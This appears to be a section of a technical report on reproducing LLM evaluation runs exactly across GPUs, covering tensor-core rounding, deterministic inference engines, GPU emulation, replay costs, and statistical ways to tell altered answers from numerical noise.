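An exact replay normally needs the same model of GPU, but not the same physical card. Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products and compared the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two versions of the A100 matched each other in every bit. Two versions of the H100 also matched each other and the H200, a later product with the same generation of tensor cores. The A40 and the L40S each matched only itself. The A40 and the A100 both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere architecture family, so a shared family does not guarantee a match.

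Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition on one type of GPU, so they do not solve this problem. *BlockLock* (2026), which makes outputs repeat by fixing the shape of each batch, guarantees identical bits only within one deployment, and it counts every GPU type and every way of dividing a model among GPUs as a separate deployment.

Differences between GPU models are large enough to make a replay fail. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper and colleagues compared the A100, L40S and H100 on three models of up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of test questions, using greedy decoding in bf16. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of questions produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs. On average, the texts first differed after 65 to 208 tokens.

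Some mismatches between GPUs come from differences in the prompt, not the hardware. The chat template of one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When the researchers' runs extended past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs for that reason alone, so they fixed the date for the reported experiments.

### Why different GPUs give different results

Most of a model's arithmetic takes place in tensor cores. In one step, a tensor core adds several products to a running total:

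new total = old total + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

It lines the numbers up with the largest one, keeps a fixed number of binary places, drops whatever lies beyond them and adds the rest. The number of products per step and the number of places vary between chips, and the manufacturers do not document them. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked them out for eleven NVIDIA GPUs. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, did the same for three generations of AMD chips. For 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit total, they found:

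| GPU | Products per step | Binary places kept | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Truncated |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | Truncated |
| NVIDIA H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 | Truncated |
| AMD MI100 | 4 in fp16, 2 in bf16 | All | To nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | To nearest |

The number of products a chip adds at once can change the result. Suppose the running total is 1 and the next sixteen products are all zero except for one in the first eight and one in the last eight, each equal to 2⁻²⁴. Just above 1, fp32 numbers are 2⁻²³ apart. The H100 adds all sixteen products at once, so the two small ones combine to 2⁻²³ and the total becomes 1 + 2⁻²³. The A100 adds eight at a time. It gets 1 + 2⁻²⁴ from the first group, truncates that to 1, and then does the same with the second group, so its total is still 1. The chip's circuits fix the order of addition within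 each step, and software cannot change it.

Two chips may do the same arithmetic in one number format but not in another. The H100 and B200 handle 16-bit inputs with the same tensor-core arithmetic, but for 8-bit floating-point inputs the H100 keeps 13 binary places and the B200 keeps 25.

Attention and RMSNorm also need exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. NVIDIA GPUs compute these in special function units, which use lookup tables that differ between architectures. Cankaya found that the results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place. A software library computes the sines and cosines that encode each token's position, and different versions of the library can return slightly different values.

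Software also selects different kernels for different chips. The A100 and L40S have the same tensor-core arithmetic for 16-bit inputs, yet their outputs differed in Cankaya's test. Cooper and colleagues separated the effect of kernel choice from that of the chips' arithmetic. They first multiplied matrices in fp32 with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, and the A100 and L40S results differed in all seven cases tested. When they ran their own tensor-core kernel with the same settings on every GPU, the A100 and L40S results matched in all nine cases, while the H100 results differed from both every time.

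Some of these choices depend on the number of cores. For the same multiplication, one common rule split each sum into 2 pieces on an A100 with 108 cores, 8 on an L40S with 142 and 16 on an H100 with 114. Other software uses autotuning, which times several kernels on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. When the researchers repeated the same search on one A100, it chose a different kernel for one of nine matrix shapes.

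### Using a different number of GPUs

Even with the right type of GPU, the verifier may have fewer of them. Suppose the inspectorate divided the model among eight GPUs with tensor parallelism and the owner has two. In some layers, each GPU computes its own share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs does not affect any sum. In others, the GPUs divide the sum itself. If X is the layer's input, W its weights and C the number of GPUs, then

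XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

and each GPU computes one of the terms. Suppose a sum has four parts, a to d. One GPU would normally calculate ((a + b) + c) + d, whereas two GPUs would calculate (a + b) + (c + d). These can round differently, and batch-invariant kernels don't prevent that.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, fix the order with a binary tree. They presented the method at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. With eight parts, the order is always

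((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can calculate the whole expression. With two GPUs, each calculates one half, and they then add the two results. With four, each starts by adding one pair. The additions are the same in every case, because the kernel within each GPU and the communication between GPUs follow the same tree.

The researchers ran each question in twelve configurations: on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs, with batches of 8, 16 and 32. They used random sampling with fixed seeds. The largest model didn't fit on one GPU, so it had nine configurations. The table gives the average number of different texts per question on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition:

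| Model | Configurations | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Batch-invariant and tree-based kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

With the tree, the probabilities of the top five tokens also matched exactly. Batch-invariant kernels alone gave consistent answers across batch sizes on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight. This fits the arithmetic, since adding two partial sums gives the same total in either order, while adding three or more may not.

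In a speed test on four GPUs, the combined method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference. Zhang and colleagues leave quantized models for future work. Their tree fixes the order in which tensor-core results are combined but doesn't change the arithmetic inside a tensor core, so it can't by itself make an A100 and an H100 produce bitwise-identical results.

### Kernels that agree across GPU types

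Cooper and colleagues avoid the differences between tensor cores by multiplying and adding on the GPU's ordinary cores. These follow IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, which specifies every bit of the result. The kernels, called ReproFuse, read the weights in bf16 and convert them to fp32 inside the processor before multiplying. They do not use autotuning. Their settings depend only on the shape of the matrices, and they add the parts of any split sum in a fixed order.

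The researchers fed identical inputs to an A100, an L40S and an H100. ReproFuse gave the same bits on all three GPUs in all seven test cases. LayerCast, an earlier method that also calculates in fp32 but lets NVIDIA's library choose the kernels, did not give the same bits on all three in any of the seven cases.

Whole answers nearly always matched too. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test, the text was identical across GPUs. In the twelfth, the text differed for one of about 1,300 mathematics problems, but the final answer was the same. LayerCast had differences in five combinations, affecting at most 0.51% of questions.

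The remaining mismatch came from attention, because ReproFuse replaces only the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers. On the H100, vLLM used an attention kernel that gave slightly different results. This affected the logits much more than the text. The gap between the top two logits was bitwise identical at 98.4% of token positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% between the H100 and the other two. A verifier with an H100 could therefore expect to reproduce almost all the text of an A100 run, but not the recorded logits.

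Even the text might not match completely in a long test. The researchers estimate the chance that a difference between GPUs changes a token as roughly

p ≈ ½ × ρ × |Δ|

where Δ is the change in the gap between the top two logits, and ρ measures how common near-ties are. Across their models, ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17. With ρ at 0.1 and Δ at 8 × 10⁻⁶, the median change in comparisons with the H100, the formula gives 0.4 changed tokens per million. A million-token test would then have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mismatch. Reducing the error tenfold would make mismatches ten times rarer, but only exact agreement would rule them out.

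ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Without tensor cores, the matrix kernels still typically took 2.4 times as long in decode, and 5.6 times as long in prefill, as the same kernels with tensor cores. All the tests used a single GPU. The inspectorate would also have to run the original evaluation with the kernels that avoid tensor cores, because they cannot reproduce a run that used other kernels.

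### Emulating the original GPU

An emulator requires no change to the original run. It calculates on an ordinary CPU what the GPU should have produced, including every rounding error. Its developers first have to work out how the GPU rounds.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) describe tests that infer this from a chip's outputs. To find how many binary places a tensor core keeps, they have it add two products that cancel, 1 and −1, and a very small third product, which they shrink until the result is zero. On the A100, the result is nonzero at 2⁻²⁴ and zero at 2⁻²⁵. Other tests show which products the chip adds together and whether it rounds or truncates. The simulator they built from the results matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, but it does not cover attention or run a whole model.

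Cankaya's emulator does both. It uses the tensor-core arithmetic that Khattak and Mikaitis and another research group had measured, and adds the rest of the calculation:

- **Special functions.** Cankaya ran the GPU's special function instructions on every possible input and saved the results. The table for exponentials covers all 4.3 billion 32-bit inputs and takes up 4 GB. Once the tables exist, the emulator no longer needs a GPU.
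- **Order of addition.** The emulator follows each kernel's path through a sum, and rounds to bf16 wherever the GPU would write a result to memory in that format.
- **Choice of kernel.** Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel cuBLAS chooses for a given matrix shape, so the emulator looks it up in a catalogue made once for each GPU model. The kernels in the catalogue use four different patterns of addition.
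- **Attention.** The emulator repeats each step of the FlashAttention-2 kernel, including places where the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition so that the GPU rounds once instead of twice.

Cankaya checked the emulator with Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 36 layers. For the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that follows attention, the emulator matched every intermediate value on an A100, L40, L40S and H100 when those GPUs used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library. For the attention block, it matched all 71 million values compared on the A100 for a 4,000-token text. It also matched the A100 on a pass through the complete model, from input tokens to logits.

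The emulator also matched cuBLAS, except on a 100-token text on the H100, where 37.9% of the values from one matrix multiplication differed. cuBLAS had used a kernel from nvjet, a proprietary family that the emulator does not model. Cankaya saw nvjet kernels mainly with texts shorter than 250 tokens. The reported comparisons processed each text in a single pass, as in prefill, so they do not show that the emulator can reproduce decode, where the GPU may use different kernels.

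Agreement on real model values matters because random tests can miss rare errors. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani had to revise their model of the MI300X four times, and one fault appeared only once in 1.25 million trials. After 10 million trials without a mismatch, they estimated that the error rate on random inputs was below about 1.4 per million. A 4-billion-parameter model performs hundreds of millions of comparable calculations per token, so an error rate just under that limit would allow hundreds of errors per token. Cankaya's longest feed-forward test on the A100 compared about 370 million values, which took tens of billions of tensor-core steps to compute, and found no differences.

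### How fast is emulation?

Cankaya did not report the emulator's speed, only an estimate of the computing power it would need. Checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three large server CPUs for a day at normal speed. Cankaya expects emulation to be at least ten times slower, so the same check would need about 30 CPUs for a day. By that estimate, 1,000 test answers of the same length would take one CPU about nine days.

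*Hawkeye*'s measured speed is far lower. Badash and colleagues needed 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that rate, the matrix multiplications for the same 1,000 answers would take one computer about 14 years. The M4 Pro is a much smaller processor, and the code was not optimised, but the gap is too large to rely on Cankaya's estimate without a measurement.

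The verifier can reduce the work by checking a random sample. If someone altered ten of the 1,000 answers in the 41% dispute, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time.

### Why a verifier might prefer an emulator

If the verifier runs the replay on the prover's own GPUs, it has to trust those GPUs. If the prover has modified the hardware or its firmware, the original run and the replay could both produce the same false result. The verifier could buy the same model of GPU elsewhere, but a verifier that is a state might be unable to buy them or might distrust the manufacturer.

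With an emulator, each side can read the source code, compile it and run it on a processor it chooses. In the 41% dispute, the owner could check the inspectorate's answers without using its machines or giving it the weights again. Cankaya suggests that the run record store a hash of a value from the end of the calculation, such as the last layer's output for the last token, instead of every intermediate value. Nearly any earlier change would alter that final value.

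The replay still requires some trust in hardware, because the lookup tables and the kernel catalogue come from real GPUs. The two sides could each measure their own GPUs and compare the results before the evaluation.

### What frontier models and other chips would require

Cankaya's emulator does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya read the code of one such Qwen model and found that the router and the experts use only operations that the emulator already reproduces. But serving programs such as vLLM combine the experts' work in specialised kernels, which the emulator would also need to support. For a model spread over many GPUs, the emulator would also have to reproduce the order in which the GPUs combine their partial sums. A developer that uses private kernels would have to disclose how those kernels add numbers.

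An emulator for AMD chips would need AMD's special functions, compilers and kernel libraries as well as the tensor-core models. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) traced one difference between NVIDIA and AMD results to fmod, which calculates the remainder of a division. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani had no access to CDNA 4, AMD's newer architecture, and neither of their studies covers Google's TPUs. Researchers have to repeat the modelling for every new generation of tensor cores, as *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) points out.

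### If the original hardware or driver is no longer available

A dispute may arise years after the test, when the data centre has replaced its GPUs. The simplest precaution is to keep a few of the original GPUs in working order, along with a full copy of the software. That copy should include the GPU driver, which is usually installed on the host machine and so may be missing from a saved software image.

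A closely related GPU may also work. In Cankaya's test, an H200 could have replaced an H100, but the test used only one prompt and three batch sizes. The H100 also comes in versions with 114 and 132 cores, so a kernel that splits its sums according to the number of cores could behave differently on each. A newer driver or library might be harmless too, as one minor CUDA update was on the A100. The inspectorate could save a short reference run, with its logits, at the time of the evaluation, so that anyone who later proposes a substitute could first check that it reproduces those logits.

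An emulator can run without the old GPU or its driver, but someone has to build and test it while both still exist. Measuring the special function tables requires the physical chip, and cataloguing the kernels requires running the original library on it. If nobody did this while the hardware was available, the verifier can still run the model on a newer GPU, but will have to judge statistically whether the differences from the original run are small enough to be rounding error.

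## What does deterministic execution cost for large models?

Deterministic execution may slow the original evaluation. Someone also has to pay for the replay, and engineers have to keep the software deterministic as models and GPUs change. Most published measurements are of the slowdown, and they range from less than 1% extra time to more than ten times the usual latency.

### How much slower is the original run?

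In this table, "ordinary" means the same serving program with its deterministic mode off:

| Date | Source and what it measured | Model and hardware | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab: its kernels in vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Ordinary vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Sept 2025 | LMSYS: SGLang's deterministic mode | Qwen3-8B, H200 | Ordinary SGLang | 34% longer on average |
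| Jan 2026 | Gond and colleagues: one matrix multiplication | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | NVIDIA's cuBLAS | 194 TFLOPS instead of 527 |
| Jan 2026 | Gond and colleagues: SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Ordinary SGLang | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| June 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4*: DeepSeek's own kernels | DeepSeek-V4, NVIDIA GPUs | None given | "Minimal" overhead, no figure |
| Aug 2026 | *CoRun*: vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-235B, several GPUs | Ordinary vLLM | 124 seconds instead of 37 |
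| Sept 2026 | Qin and colleagues: Vosti | Llama and Gemma models, one H200 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 1.36–3.19 times the decode speed |
| Nov 2026 | Xin and colleagues: deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Ordinary vLLM and SGLang | 1.67–10.3 times the latency per token |
| Nov 2026 | Xin and colleagues: Detent | The same | The same | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per token |
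| Nov 2026 | *BlockLock*: fixed batch shapes | Five models of up to 14 billion parameters; A6000, A100, H100 | Ordinary batching in PyTorch | 0.5–0.8% more latency |

(A TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second.)

These results are not directly comparable. Vosti's gain is relative to another deterministic mode, and Vosti is still slower than ordinary vLLM and SGLang. Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS timed a fixed workload from start to finish, whereas Xin and colleagues mostly measured latency on servers that kept receiving new requests. If requests arrive faster than a server can finish them, a queue forms, and a moderate slowdown causes a long wait. The widest gaps between Detent and the engines' own modes occurred in runs where the queue kept growing. In two cases where the researchers limited traffic to what each mode could handle, the engines' modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times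 as long as Detent. Total completion time is the better guide for evaluations because they are fixed workloads.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast in a 2026 version as in the older version that Gond and colleagues had modified.

Most of the slowdown comes from matrix multiplication. For one decode step of Qwen3-235B, *CoRun* reports that each of the four groups of matrix multiplications took 9 to 19 milliseconds longer with batch-invariant kernels. Attention added 14 milliseconds and RMSNorm only 0.2. Thinking Machines Lab put the loss in matrix multiplication at about 20%, but Gond and colleagues measured 63% for the lab's kernels on an H100, using a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the gap to the lack of split-K and newer hardware features that cuBLAS uses. DeepSeek's engineers report that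 their replacement for split-K matches or beats it in most major cases, which suggests much of the loss comes from unoptimised code rather than batch invariance.

On a shared server, the slowdown can also affect requests that don't need determinism. In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of 11 concurrent requests needed a repeatable answer, but SGLang had to use the slower kernels for all of them, so throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

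### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them with a pass that always has the same shape. If the check covers four tokens, the server starts with one confirmed token and generates three more in whatever batch is convenient. The checking pass then processes all four at once and computes which token should follow each.

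If the checking pass produces the same three new tokens, the server keeps them and adds the next token, which the pass also produces. If the results first differ at the second token, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the checking pass's token, discards the third and continues from there. In both cases, the server overwrites the KV cache with the checking pass's values, so rounding differences from the fast kernels can't affect later tokens.

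Checking more tokens at once uses the GPU more efficiently but wastes more work after a disagreement. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches of several requests together. When one request in 11 needed determinism, it produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary rate of 931.

An operator has to keep the shape of the checking pass fixed, along with its attention settings and the way the GPUs combine partial sums. The server must also avoid mixing prompts arbitrarily during prefill, but the batches used for fast generation can vary freely.

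LLM-42 is less attractive when every answer has to be reproducible, as in an evaluation. When Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and ran all requests deterministically, its median latency was 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's. Chu and colleagues' MarginGate reduces checking by verifying only the steps where the leading tokens have similar scores, but the result then depends on a threshold calibrated in advance.

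### Padding every batch to the same size

CoRun relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone during prefill and pads every decode batch to a fixed number of slots, 256 in the tests. If only 200 requests are active, the other 56 slots hold dummy tokens.

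The operator has to fix the model, the hardware, the software, the number of GPUs and the number of places in the batch. CoRun also turns off split-KV in decode, adds results across GPUs in a fixed order, and ties each random-number generator to a request rather than to a place in the batch.

Across three large mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gain was smallest when only a few long answers were still running, because most places in the batch were then empty. With only one active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padding exceeded 64 places. An evaluation with 1,000 short items can keep the batch full for most of the run, which ten long tasks cannot do.

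Processing prompts one at a time is also slow. *BlockLock* avoids the delay by processing them together in rows of a fixed width, so that a longer prompt in one row cannot change the padding in another. The batch size, row width, and attention software must all stay the same. In *BlockLock*'s tests, a CoRun-style system took more than three times as long as ordinary shared batching, though the tests used small batches, the worst case for padding.

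### Fixing the choice of kernel

Detent keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and stops the batch from affecting which kernel the software picks. Xin and colleagues rewrote the selection rules as small programs. A solver traces every way the batch could affect a choice, then finds the smallest set of values that must be held constant to prevent it. For Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, six values were enough, three for attention and three for combining results across GPUs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, needed nine.

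A tuner then looks for the fastest permitted settings on a sample of the expected work. This took between 10 and 19 minutes per workload. The replay must use the same settings, model, engine version, GPU type and number of GPUs. If the traffic changes, the answers still repeat, but the server may slow down. On long documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents.

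The method also works with seeded sampling. On three models of up to 70 billion parameters, all 512 sampled answers per model were bit-for-bit identical when rerun in other batches and with different cache contents. Throughput was 84% to 92% of ordinary SGLang's. The test also showed that in SGLang's own deterministic mode, sampled answers changed when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule, so all requests in a test run in that mode should use the same rule.

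Some 8-bit number formats remain a problem. If a server rescales a whole batch by one factor calculated from all its values, one request's numbers can affect how another's are rounded, even when every kernel and setting is fixed. Xin and colleagues recommend using a separate factor for each token, or one chosen in advance.

### Checking a known answer is cheaper than generating it

A replay that regenerates every token takes about as much compute as the original run. But the verifier already has the recorded answers, so it can often avoid regenerating them.

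The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer to the model together, as a single prompt. One prefill pass gives the logits at every position, and the verifier applies the recorded seed to see which token the sampler would choose at each one. If the choice matches the recorded token throughout the answer, then generating the answer would have produced the same text. A 1,000-token answer takes roughly 1,000 passes to generate but only one to check.

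Gond and colleagues estimate that prefill is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as decode. In their tests, checking a token took as little as 0.05 milliseconds, or 50 seconds for a million tokens. Generating a million tokens at the ordinary rate of 931 per second would take 18 minutes. The advantage shrinks if the server generates many answers at once, because decode then uses the GPU more efficiently.

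This shortcut works as an exact check only if prefill and decode produce identical bits. In earlier tests, vLLM's deterministic mode met this condition on a Llama model, while SGLang's with the Triton attention kernel almost never did. Xin and colleagues found that with Detent, all 512 sampled answers per model still matched when they rescored the finished texts. CoRun does not guarantee a match because it runs prefill and decode in different shapes, so the verifier may have to generate the answers again. An inspectorate choosing an engine should consider how much compute the replay needs as well as the speed of the original run.

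Replay takes much less computing time than cryptographic proof, which lets a verifier check a computation without having the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that proving a single run of Llama-2-70B took 13.9 hours, with the proof covering only five randomly chosen pieces of the computation out of 163. Nearly all of that time went into running the model in integer arithmetic to produce a record for the proof. Verifying the finished proof took 46 seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers on one machine would take about 19 months. Emulating the GPU on a CPU is also much slower than replaying on a GPU.

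### Replaying a random sample

A verifier can save more by replaying only some of the answers. Suppose the inspectorate altered 30 of the 1,000 answers and the owner replays 100 chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses all 30 is the number of ways to choose 100 answers from the 970 unaltered ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 100 from all 1,000:

P(at least one found) = 1 − C(970, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 96%

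The chance of finding an altered answer depends heavily on how many there are. If there are ten, the margin in the 41% dispute, a sample of 100 would include at least one only about 65% of the time.

If the owner suspects that somebody inflated the score, it can improve its chance of finding an altered answer by sampling only from the passing answers. An altered answer can raise the score only if the grader passed it, so any alterations that inflated the score are among the 410 passes. If ten of those are altered, a random sample of 100 would include at least one about 94% of the time. An inspectorate that suspects somebody lowered the score would sample from the 590 failures instead.

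The sample has to remain unpredictable until both sides have fixed the record, or a cheat could alter only the answers that nobody will check. The two sides can use the joint seed procedure to draw the sample at random. If replaying the sample reveals an altered answer, the verifier can replay the rest. Replaying a few answers is usually enough to detect a change that affects every item, such as a different model or prompt template.

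### Running at full speed and logging the batch

Cankaya argues that the original run need not be slower, because the operator can use ordinary kernels at full speed and log the batch size of each forward pass. The replay then uses the same batch sizes, with filler in place of requests that don't need checking.

This moves the extra work to the replay. Prefill and decode generally produce different bits on ordinary kernels, so the verifier has to repeat each decode step in a separate pass, even though it can feed in the recorded tokens. It can combine sampled answers in one batch only where their recorded batch sizes agree.

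Whether logging or a deterministic engine takes less time overall depends on how often tests are replayed. Suppose a test takes 60 minutes on ordinary kernels and 70 on a deterministic engine, near the upper end of Detent's range. Suppose also that a full replay takes 60 minutes with logged batches and 7 with prefill checking on the deterministic engine. If every test is replayed, logging takes 120 minutes per test and the deterministic engine takes 77. If no tests are replayed, logging takes 60 and the deterministic engine takes 70. The totals are equal when about one test in five is replayed. Logging therefore looks best for monitoring a large commercial service, where an inspector would check only a tiny share of requests.

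A log of batch sizes is also not enough for some kernels and models, such as Gemma. *BlockLock* reports a further exception on an H100, where NVIDIA's default cuDNN attention software produced different text when the same prompt was run repeatedly, alone in its batch. Turning that software off made the runs match bit for bit. An operator would need to check for such problems before relying on a log.

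### Agent runs that last for days

Long agent runs depend heavily on the cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long, multi-turn agent work now dominates production inference. Their benchmark includes contexts of over a million tokens, with a cache hit rate above 95%.

Turning off cache reuse is the simplest way to make a short test repeatable, but it greatly increases the computation in a long agent test. If an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, a server with a cache processes 100,000 tokens. Without a cache, it processes 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second, and so on up to 100,000 on the last, for a total of about 5 million. A long agent test therefore needs an engine that produces the same bits whether or not it reuses the cache.

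Agent tests may also have only a few requests running at once, each with a very long text. Padding then wastes most of the batch, and attention kernels that don't split the text leave much of the GPU idle. Detent can still split the text, but Xin and colleagues have not yet tested it on training runs with agents. Qin and colleagues timed Vosti on four simulated agent sessions of six turns each. The sessions ran 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as with vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than with its ordinary modes. They started with 16,000 tokens, far fewer than a run lasting days could accumulate.

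Replaying a three-day run can take less than three days. The record already contains the text for every turn, so if prefill and decode give bitwise-identical results, the verifier can check the model's part of the transcript without waiting for the tools and can divide the work among many machines. If the agent's software summarised or shortened the transcript during the run, the record has to include each version that the model read. The verifier can rerun the tools separately, starting from several points at once if snapshots of the sandbox were saved.

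Sampling whole tasks is much less useful when a test has few of them. If two of 50 agent tasks were altered, replaying five at random would find at least one of the two only 19% of the time. It makes more sense here to check all the model's output by prefill and use sampling only for slow tools.

### Engineering upkeep

Deterministic software needs maintenance because new models and GPUs bring new kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode initially worked on at most two GPUs per model; larger setups needed different kernels to combine results across GPUs. vLLM's batch-invariant mode turns off three faster methods of doing this and has separate tuning tables for different GPU generations.

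Reading the source code does not always show whether two kernels agree. Xin and colleagues found that two tile widths in the same attention library gave different results for 31 of 32 log-probabilities, while 18 configurations of a mixture-of-experts kernel agreed in every bit. Measuring all 18,472 configurations of that attention library once would have taken a four-GPU machine about 4.8 days. Detent avoids this measurement by fixing the configuration, but someone still has to write the selection program for each kind of kernel and rerun the solver for each new engine version.

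Formal proof leaves more of the work to engineers. A computer checks Vosti's long engine proof in under a minute, but engineers may have to revise the proof whenever they change the engine. Designs that keep the standard kernels need less specialised code. *CoRun*'s main change is a wrapper around vLLM's scheduler. *BlockLock* needs no new kernels, but its operator has to validate every combination of hardware and software.

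An inspectorate can limit this work by freezing one tested software version for each evaluation. It then has to repeat the validation only when a new model or GPU requires different software.

### Can an evaluation simply bear the overhead?

Deterministic execution is fast enough for most tests with short answers. In LMSYS's measurements on one H200 with an 8-billion-parameter model, SGLang took 31 seconds in its ordinary mode and 44 in its deterministic mode to process 256 requests with about 1,000 tokens of output each. At those rates, 1,000 such answers would take about three minutes instead of two. A tenfold slowdown would make a one-hour test take ten hours, which is inconvenient but acceptable if the result decides whether a model needs extra safeguards.

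If every request takes a third longer, a company serving the public needs roughly a third more GPUs to handle the same traffic. This is why LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. But an agreement can require exact replay of evaluations without requiring deterministic execution of all commercial traffic.

Running a test on slower, deterministic kernels seems to have little effect on scores, though the owner might object that it measures something different from the product. In Xin and colleagues' tests on 1,319 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-70B scored between 94.6% and 94.9% on ordinary SGLang, 94.7% in its deterministic mode, and 94.8% with Detent. A result within a few items of a threshold could still land above or below it depending on the engine, so the two parties need to agree on an engine before the test.

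The overhead matters more when the evaluation is large, for example when testers give hundreds of agents several days each and many attempts per task. A 10% slowdown could then occupy many GPUs for extra hours, and a mode that takes three times as long might not finish before a release deadline. If the test has to share a commercial server, LLM-42 would let the operator mark only the test requests as deterministic and leave other customers' requests on the fast path.

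## If the replay does not match, can manipulation be told from noise?

A verifier can usually distinguish a different model, seed or number format from rounding noise by measuring how far each recorded token is from the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. A few altered tokens are much harder to identify. If the prover ran the test several times and kept the answers it liked, these measurements may show nothing wrong.

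If the original run did not use a deterministic engine, or the verifier does not have the right GPUs, some mismatches are inevitable, and the verifier has to decide which ones are too large to be noise.

### How much noise alone changes scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same tests with greedy decoding on twelve server configurations. They used two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the twelve configurations in bf16, in percentage points:

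| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics, 30 problems) | MATH500 (mathematics, 500 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Easy (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The standard deviation of 9.2 points on AIME amounts to less than three problems, because the test has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. It is still as large as random sampling could be expected to produce, since Miller's formula gives an upper bound of 9.1 points for 30 questions. The MATH500 figures are a better guide to a large test. If a 1,000-item test had the same noise per question as MATH500, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 to 1.1 points, so a ten-item difference between two honest runs would not be unusual.

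The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The length of their answers to a given AIME problem also varied across configurations, with a standard deviation that averaged more than 9,000 tokens under a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. For the other two models it was at most 211 tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties between the two most likely tokens are common in reasoning models. On MATH500, more than 90% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's answers differed somewhere among the twelve configurations in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

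Those experiments changed the hardware as well as the batch size. In the load experiment described earlier, Xin and colleagues kept the hardware fixed. The fuller results for the 1,319 problems, at three levels of load, are:

| Model | Texts that changed | Answers that changed | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7% and 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.6% and 94.9% |

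Load changed the text of more than half of Qwen's responses, but Qwen's score changed by only four problems. Most of the changed responses reached the same answer as before, and the answers that did change largely cancelled out in the score. A stable average is therefore no evidence that individual answers are stable, which matters when the dispute is about particular items.

Noise should turn passes into failures about as often as it turns failures into passes, whereas someone inflating a score would create only false passes. The verifier can therefore rerun the evaluation and count the changes in each direction. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and Xin and colleagues used it to compare the accuracy of different engines.

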